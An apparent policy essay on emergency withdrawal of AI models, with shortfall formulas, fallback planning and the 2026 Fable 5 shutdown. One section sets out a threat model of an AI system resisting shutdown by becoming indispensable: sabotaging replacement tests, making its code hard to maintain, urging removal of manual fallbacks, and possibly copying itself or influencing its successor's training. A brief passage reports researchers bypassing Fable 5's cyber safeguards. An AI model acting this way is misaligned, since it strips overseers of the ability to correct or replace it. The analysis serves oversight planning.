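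Customers notice the shortage too. The analyst Nick Patience cited a November 2026 survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits come from the plan a customer has bought, so they do not prove that computing capacity had run out. Still, if Anthropic withdrew Claude, its customers would turn to two services whose limits already slow or block work at about a third of the companies that use them.

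Making more chips would take time and a lot of money. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers wanted still more. That is more than a thousand times what Autoliv set aside to expand its Utah inflator plant.

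However, spare capacity includes more than idle machines. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI hardware is not used by the leading developers, and some of the rest probably runs smaller companies' models, image generators and systems that recommend products or videos. The leading developers also use chips for research and for training new models, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates separately from inference. Owners could interrupt some of this work in an emergency.

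Without a plan, replacement capacity would go to whoever paid most. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. A software company could then outbid a hospital, however urgent the hospital's need. NHTSA had to rank cars by risk because replacement airbag parts were scarce. Nobody has drawn up such a ranking for the users of an AI model.

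### How close the alternatives are

A substitute must also be capable enough to do the withdrawn model's work. Rival developers' best models are often similar in capability, but a rival normally runs its model only on hardware it controls. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. How well other companies could fill a gap therefore depends partly on how close open-weight models are in capability to the best closed models.

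*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. A publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The longer lag would matter to a government agency or bank that cannot use a Chinese model.

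A three-month lag is short compared with the 17 months Ford needed for one replacement inflator, and it allows a rough estimate of how much work an open-weight model could take over. If token use has kept growing tenfold a year, volume 93 days ago was about 55 percent of today's. The best public model then was no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro is now, so Kimi could do that work if customers still have the same work to do. The share it could take over is probably higher, because much of the growth since then must be more of the same kind of work.

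Other measures are less favorable. The lag on Epoch AI's own index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and a customer's own tasks are more like the private tests. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a different index on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. None of these scores shows whether Kimi will handle a customer's insurance claims properly.

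### Testing, integration and lost skills

Connecting a different model can be quick. Willison tried Kimi with a single command, using a tool that works with any service accepting requests in OpenAI's format. A person asking questions in a chat window may need a few minutes to switch.

It takes longer to find out whether the new model does the job. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shelby (2026) warns that an AI system can keep returning answers on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. His example is a bank's credit model that keeps scoring every application after its scores have stopped being accurate. A hurried replacement could fail in the same way, and the bank's ordinary monitoring would show no fault. The bank therefore has to check the new model's answers on its own cases before relying on it. Ford's crash tests had a similar purpose, but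 Ford could test an inflator once for all the owners of a car model. Thousands of companies use the same AI model for different work, and each has to do its own tests.

Shelby sorts a company's uses of AI by what would happen if the model disappeared. A use is "substitutable" if the company could adopt another model with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the company could fall back on something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules, without disrupting the service too much. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative.

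A company can move from the second class to the third without noticing. One of Shelby's examples is a firm that uses an AI assistant for customers' questions but still has a call center that could handle them all. If the firm then cuts the call center to save money, its plans may still list a fallback that no longer works. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional" and argues that a manual process counts only if the company staffs it, keeps its people competent and practices using it. He gives no measurements of how fast unused skills fade, so his argument supports running drills but doesn't show how many companies would fail them. But he does identify a way in which a successful model becomes harder to replace, since fewer people remain who could take the work back as more of it goes to the model.

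### The hardware that withdrawal frees

When a dealer removed a defective inflator, the old part was useless as a replacement for anyone else. When a developer withdraws an AI model, the chips that ran it become free, and the developer can load an older model onto them the same day. This is the main difference between the two kinds of shortage. The work that nobody can take over is

*shortfall* = *D* − (*S* + *f* × *H*)

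where *D* is the displaced work, *S* the spare capacity elsewhere, *H* the capacity that withdrawal frees, and *f* the share of *H* that an acceptable substitute can use. If the result is negative, there is no shortfall. For inflators *H* was zero, so everything depended on *S*.

Suppose a model does 100 units of work a day, other providers could take on 10 more, and the hardware freed by withdrawing the model could do 100.

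| Case | *D* | *S* | *H* | *f* | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is only in the newest version | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.95 | none |
| The developer's older models share the fault | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 85 |

In the first case, the developer goes back to the previous version, which most customers were using a few months earlier. That version can do nearly all the work, and the other providers have enough spare capacity for the rest. In the second, the developer has no safe model of its own and can use only a twentieth of the hardware, perhaps to run a small open-weight model it had already tested. Doubling the spare capacity elsewhere would reduce the shortfall only from 85 to 75, but raising *f* to 0.5 would reduce it to 40. As long as *H* is much larger than *S*, preparing a substitute to run on the freed hardware reduces the shortfall more than finding spare machines.

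*H* need not equal *D*. An older model can do more work than the withdrawn one on the same chips if it is smaller, or less if it is less efficient. Like the earlier formula for inflators, this one wrongly treats all units as interchangeable. Suppose the older model can do the 70 units of routine work but not the 30 units of difficult work. The formula gives a shortfall of 20. If the spare capacity elsewhere can also do only routine work, the true shortfall is 30, and 10 units of capacity stay idle.

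The formula also omits the time customers need to test a substitute and connect to it. If customers switched at an even pace over 60 days, they would lose the equivalent of 30 days' work even if there were enough hardware from the first day.

### When the freed hardware is little help

An older model may share the withdrawn model's fault, especially if the developer trained both in similar ways. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models, therefore includes the option of withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. A like-for-like replacement inflator was safe for years, but an older model with the same fault could be dangerous as soon as the developer restored it.

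Competitors' models may share the fault, which would reduce *S* along with *f*. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose safety filters fail because outsiders have used a leaked model to design better attacks. The company removes all access to its own model, and the industry meets to discuss whether to withdraw others. Withdrawing those too would displace more work and leave fewer acceptable substitutes.

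If a government withdraws a model because it is too good at breaking into computer systems, a replacement with the same ability would be just as dangerous. An older, weaker model could take over the ordinary work, so *f* would still be high for most customers, but it would be close to zero for security companies that used that ability to find and repair flaws.

After a serious deception about safety tests, a government might also refuse to accept any of the developer's models, old or new. NHTSA and the carmakers faced a similar difficulty with Takata, which they kept in production because they needed its parts. AI hardware is easier to separate from the company that uses it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own most of the capacity that Anthropic runs on, according to Patience, and they could use it for other developers' models, though contracts might delay this. Anthropic also rents computing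 from SpaceX under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Other models might also need adapting to the chips. For a suspect developer, *f* could therefore begin near zero and rise over some months.

*H* also depends on how a company withdraws a model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish removing a model from the market, which leaves the machines free, from cutting power to the machines or destroying them. Investigators may also want to isolate some machines and preserve evidence on them. Such steps may be necessary if the model could spread or somebody has tampered with the machines, but they would remove the main advantage AI withdrawal has over a recall.

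Finally, there may be no other model that can do the task. This is most likely for work that only the newest model made possible, and the customers who do it may have no staff who have done it by hand. Their loss would be real, but because these uses are so new, fewer people will have had time to build essential services on them.

### Keeping a fallback ready

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that AI developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger people. The options were to go back to an earlier model, switch to ordinary software or human operators, or keep the model running for a short list of approved customers. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted contracts to require such plans and allow the developer to restrict access.

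Keeping approved customers on the model reduces *D*, so it works even when no substitute exists. It rations access by need, with emergency services and power companies first. But it fails if the danger can reach those customers too. In the scenario with the leaked model, the company rejects an approved list because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

Later proposals are similar, and they too leave much of the detail to others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for standard playbooks that cover when to cut off access and when to return to an earlier version, and for exercises to test those playbooks. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, lists reduced or manual operation among the things an incident plan must support. Neither recommendation specifies how much of a model's work the fallback should be able to handle, or how soon.

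Developers' own arrangements mostly cover scheduled retirements of old models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four providers had partial procedures for limiting access, suspending customers, retiring models or shutting down. OpenAI, for example, emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to switch. Customers would not get that notice in an emergency withdrawal. Routine retirements are still useful practice, because a customer who has changed models twice in a year knows which tests to run and whom to call.

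Anthropic committed to preparing procedures for "restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated" and to running exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) welcomed this but noted that it described future plans and gave little detail. The commitment also does not cover what customers would use instead.

A good fallback for a hosted model should cost little compared with a stock of replacement inflators. The developer has to store an older model's weights, keep the software that runs it working, and test it for each serious fault found in the new model. The developer doesn't have to keep spare chips idle, because withdrawing the new model frees the chips it ran on. Customers can send a small share of their real work to the fallback every week and compare the two models' answers, which would also show them when the fallback had fallen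 too far behind. An older model would not help if every older model shared the fault, so customers with critical services also need another developer's model or a practiced manual process.

An open-weight model is attractive as a backup because no developer can take it away, but this also means its developer could not withdraw it if it later proved dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because nobody can enforce restrictions on copies that other people hold.

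### Does being irreplaceable protect a model?

A shortage of substitutes can protect the product that causes it. Suppose an authority withdraws a model only if the expected harm from leaving it in use exceeds the value of the work that people would lose:

*h* > *v* × *shortfall*

where *h* is the expected harm per day and *v* the value of one unit of work. In the first case in the table, the shortfall is zero and even a small danger justifies withdrawal, apart from the cost of switching. In the second, the authority would tolerate any harm worth less than 85 units of work a day. A developer could therefore make an order against its model less likely by leaving customers without an alternative. It could delete older models, encourage customers to build on features that no rival offers, or persuade them that they no longer need a call center.

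O'Brien and colleagues expected this pressure to grow if companies had no such plan. As more people used a model, and for more sensitive work, customers and shareholders would object more strongly to restrictions, and regulators might join them. Companies withdrew some early models within days, before customers had built anything important on them.

The argument extends to an AI system that tries to avoid shutdown. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in operation, because it can do little toward the goal once it is off. Making itself indispensable would alarm people less than open resistance, because it would look like good service. A system that writes most of a company's software could make the code hard for anyone else to maintain. It could also advise managers to drop a manual process, or do poor work when asked to help test its replacement. Each step would have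 an innocent explanation, but together they would reduce *S* and *f*.

Leaving a fallback unready is a gamble for a developer, because an order to withdraw the model may come anyway. If a ready fallback would save 80 percent of the developer's revenue after a withdrawal, not having one makes the loss five times as large. Going without one then lowers the expected loss only if it makes a withdrawal less than a fifth as likely. Customers can also leave for a competitor that offers them a fallback.

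Another objection is that dependence attracts attention. Shelby advises companies to treat critical uses without a fallback as their most serious exposure and to redesign them. In Britain, the Treasury can place a supplier under special supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system. But supervisors whose job is to keep a service running may be reluctant to see anyone switch it off, which weakens this objection.

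A more serious difficulty for the AI system is that dependence protects the work more than the model that does it. Carmakers needed Takata's production lines, but they let the company be broken up and sold. A developer can likewise put a successor in the same role, so the system would gain only the time it took to prepare one. A few months might be enough if the system could use them to copy itself elsewhere or influence its successor's training, but otherwise the delay would be worth little.

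The protection also weakens as the danger grows. If a model seemed likely to help someone start a pandemic, *h* would be far larger than the value of any lost work, and the authority should withdraw the model however large the shortfall. Dependence matters most when the harm is moderate or the evidence uncertain. Takata's inflators were in that position in 2014, when NHTSA and the company were still arguing over whether a few ruptures justified a national recall.

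Customers who let their own skills lapse because a model is cheap and reliable can become as dependent on it as they would through a deliberate strategy, so their dependence is not evidence that the developer, or the model, intended it. An investigator would need more specific evidence, such as internal messages about removing alternatives or a pattern of poor work by the model only on tasks involving a replacement.

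## What happened when AI models were withdrawn

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic restored them on July 1. This is the closest case so far to an emergency recall of an AI model, but the withdrawal put little strain on substitute capacity because Anthropic's older models stayed in service and few customers had had time to build anything on the new ones.

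### Why the government acted

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

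The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that former White House AI czar David Sacks said it could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official called the order a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

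Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publicly name a specific threat to counter the argument. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal did little to improve security, because it sent users to other models with the same ability.

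### Less than five hours from order to shutdown

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that evening that the company would disable both models for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

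The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. He received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic still offered.

At the software vendor Cosmic, customers' AI agents were rerouted to Opus 4.8 automatically, and Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* warned that they would stay there until somebody switched them back. This kept the agents running, but an automatic switch skips the testing that a new model needs. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised companies not to rely on automatic switching. It recommended that they decide for each use whether another model was good enough, and pause work that could not tolerate lower quality or different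 safety behavior. Work that required the best model might have to go back to people.

The most specific complaint of harm came from Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology startup with employees in Canada. It sued the government on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" damage to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company must show irreparable harm to get a court to suspend an order, so the wording is weak evidence of how much Legion lost. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Gartner, a research and advisory firm, thought this limited the immediate impact on organizations. Nobody has published a measurement of the work customers lost.

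### Where the work went

The best evidence on substitution comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) collected OpenRouter's traffic data for June. The table shows approximately how many trillions of tokens users sent each week, calculated from the article's totals, shares and daily counts. GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

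| Week | All models | Anthropic | GLM | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| June 9–15 (Fable 5 available until June 12) | 29 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

In the last week of June, after Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic's traffic was only about 5 percent lower than in the launch week and more than 20 percent higher than before the launch. The figures do not follow individual customers, but the simplest explanation is that most of Fable 5's users went back to Anthropic's older models. In terms of the shortfall formula, only the newest version was treated as faulty, and Anthropic could use the freed hardware to run older ones.

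*Quantitative Analysis* concludes instead that GLM took most of the market share Anthropic lost, but the timing doesn't support this. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the shutdown, GLM-5.1 handled about 50 billion tokens, less than its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. A cheap new model would have attracted users even without the shutdown. The article also puts GLM's share in early June at zero, apparently because it left GLM-5.1 out of the weekly shares, which makes the later gain look larger than it was.

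Some of Fable 5's users may have moved to OpenAI, whose traffic on OpenRouter grew by about 0.6 trillion tokens a week. The Next Web noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost half as much as Fable 5. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers' behavior is weak evidence of how a bank that has built its software around one developer would cope. Token counts also don't show whether the substitute did the work as well. There are no public figures for the load on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude's own apps during those weeks.

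### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could then restore the model to a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This was close to the approved list that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed in 2023, but it came two weeks after the shutdown, too late to prevent a gap in which defenders of power grids and banks had to do without the model.

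The less restricted model thus came back before the one with strong safeguards, which makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses the model. But many of Anthropic's foreign partners were also defending their own systems, and they were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so customers got back a somewhat less useful product. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

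This repair took less than three weeks to develop, compared with Ford's 17 months for one replacement inflator. Anthropic could also install the repair for every user at once.

Computing capacity still limited how much people could use the restored model. Subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and had to pay extra beyond that. The withdrawal did not cause this scarcity, since Anthropic had planned before the order to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22. Anthropic extended the offer several times in July. Willison attributed the latest extension to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered to be in the same class.

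GPT-5.6 would have been the closest substitute for Fable 5 during the withdrawal, but the government was keeping both models from the public in the last days of June. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved organizations, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had lifted the limits. The withdrawal put most users back where they had been on June 8, which was tolerable because they had worked that way for months. The same order would have been much more disruptive after a year of relying on Fable 5.

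### Withdrawals that affected only some users

Gartner described the June order as the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model (a general model on which others build products), but Italy arguably did so earlier. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

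Italy is also one of the few cases where researchers measured the effect. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The recovery may therefore have come more from programmers evading the block than from their switching to substitutes. A larger follow-up by the same economists found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

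A longer withdrawal has affected the US government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also stopped defense contractors from using Claude in government work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Claude, and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. This case could provide more evidence about dependence than the June order, because some agencies and contractors had used Claude for much longer than three days. But there is no public account of what they replaced it with or how well the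 replacements worked.

OpenAI has withdrawn versions of GPT-4o, long the standard model in ChatGPT, without any government order. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and didn't require users to test or install anything.

That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice on the day it introduced GPT-5. GPT-5 was more capable and OpenAI gave it to everyone, but many people objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made the new model seem worse on its first day. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Software developers could still use it in their applications throughout.

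Test scores do not fully show whether one model can replace another, because someone who uses a model for companionship may reject a substitute that programmers would prefer. The return of GPT-4o also shows that a developer can quickly reverse a withdrawal if it has kept the old model, although in this case the developer had no safety reason to resist the complaints.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. The share was low partly because people on the free plan could no longer choose it. With hundreds of millions of users, that was still several hundred thousand people, and there are no good figures on what they moved to.

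### Outages as short withdrawals

A service outage removes a model without notice, so it might show whether rivals can absorb the demand, but the evidence is thin. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT failed for several hours, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble the same morning. Journalists suggested that ChatGPT's users had overloaded the other two services. That is plausible, but a coincidence or a shared technical fault would look the same from outside. ChatGPT had another long outage on June 10, 2025, and there is no comparable evidence that it brought down a rival.

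On November 18, 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude for a few hours. Two developers' services can therefore fail together even if their models have nothing in common. A company that keeps a second developer's model as its fallback should check whether both developers depend on the same network provider or data centers.

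Outages are a poor test of whether substitutes could meet demand, because most people wait a few hours rather than retrain staff or rewrite software. During the longer withdrawals, users still had at least one close alternative, whether an older Claude model, GPT-5 or a way around Italy's block. No withdrawal so far has removed every model of a given ability for months, which is when a shortage like that of replacement Takata inflators would be most likely.

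### The American power to withdraw a model

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires a named company to get a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally need. Commerce had earlier used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both fit awkwardly, because Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had held in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the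 House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless found the legal basis at least plausible.

Neither power requires officials to consider how many people depend on a model or to give those people time to stop using it. Under the 2018 act behind both powers, officials must consider how controls on an emerging technology would affect its development in the United States, but that is different from considering the effect on customers.

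Commerce can still allow a transition. In 2019, after restricting exports to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, it issued a 90-day license so that operators could keep existing networks running, then extended it repeatedly. It used similar discretion when it exempted Mythos 5's trusted partners. A few weeks' grace for Fable 5 might have given Anthropic time to build a nationality check and let American customers keep the model. Without that check, the order against foreign users led to the model being withdrawn for everyone. An immediate cutoff would have been justified if the danger was as grave as Sacks believed, but then it is hard to see why models that could do the same things stayed available.

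Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the order for coming after release and without agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous. The government has since put more effort into checks before release. An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but, as Just Security pointed out, created no mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers.

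Stopping a model before release has a large practical advantage because no customer's work depends on it yet, so nobody needs a replacement. But checks before release will miss some faults, as happened with Takata's inflators, which passed their tests when new. Customers therefore also need to know what would happen if the government withdrew a model later, and they can't learn that from an unpublished framework.

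Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls are also less effective for open-weight models, although they can still work at certain chokepoints. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the Fable order, and no letter to Z.ai could have retrieved the downloaded copies.

### The European power

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

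The act contains no explicit test of dependence and no fixed transition period. The Commission can still weigh the harm to users and phase in a restriction, because the act uses the words "necessary and appropriate" and EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. It can also talk with the provider first and accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead of demanding withdrawal.

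For AI systems, the act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which can mean disabling systems already in use. If the Commission applied the same distinction to models, it could close a model to new customers first and give existing customers time to switch to another. This would suit a model whose danger grows with the number of users, but it would not stop an existing customer who is misusing the model.

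A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before such a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. This period is meant to let the provider defend itself, and the act does not require it to warn customers during it. A provider that did warn them would give them about two weeks to test a substitute, compared with the few hours Fable 5's users had on a Friday evening.
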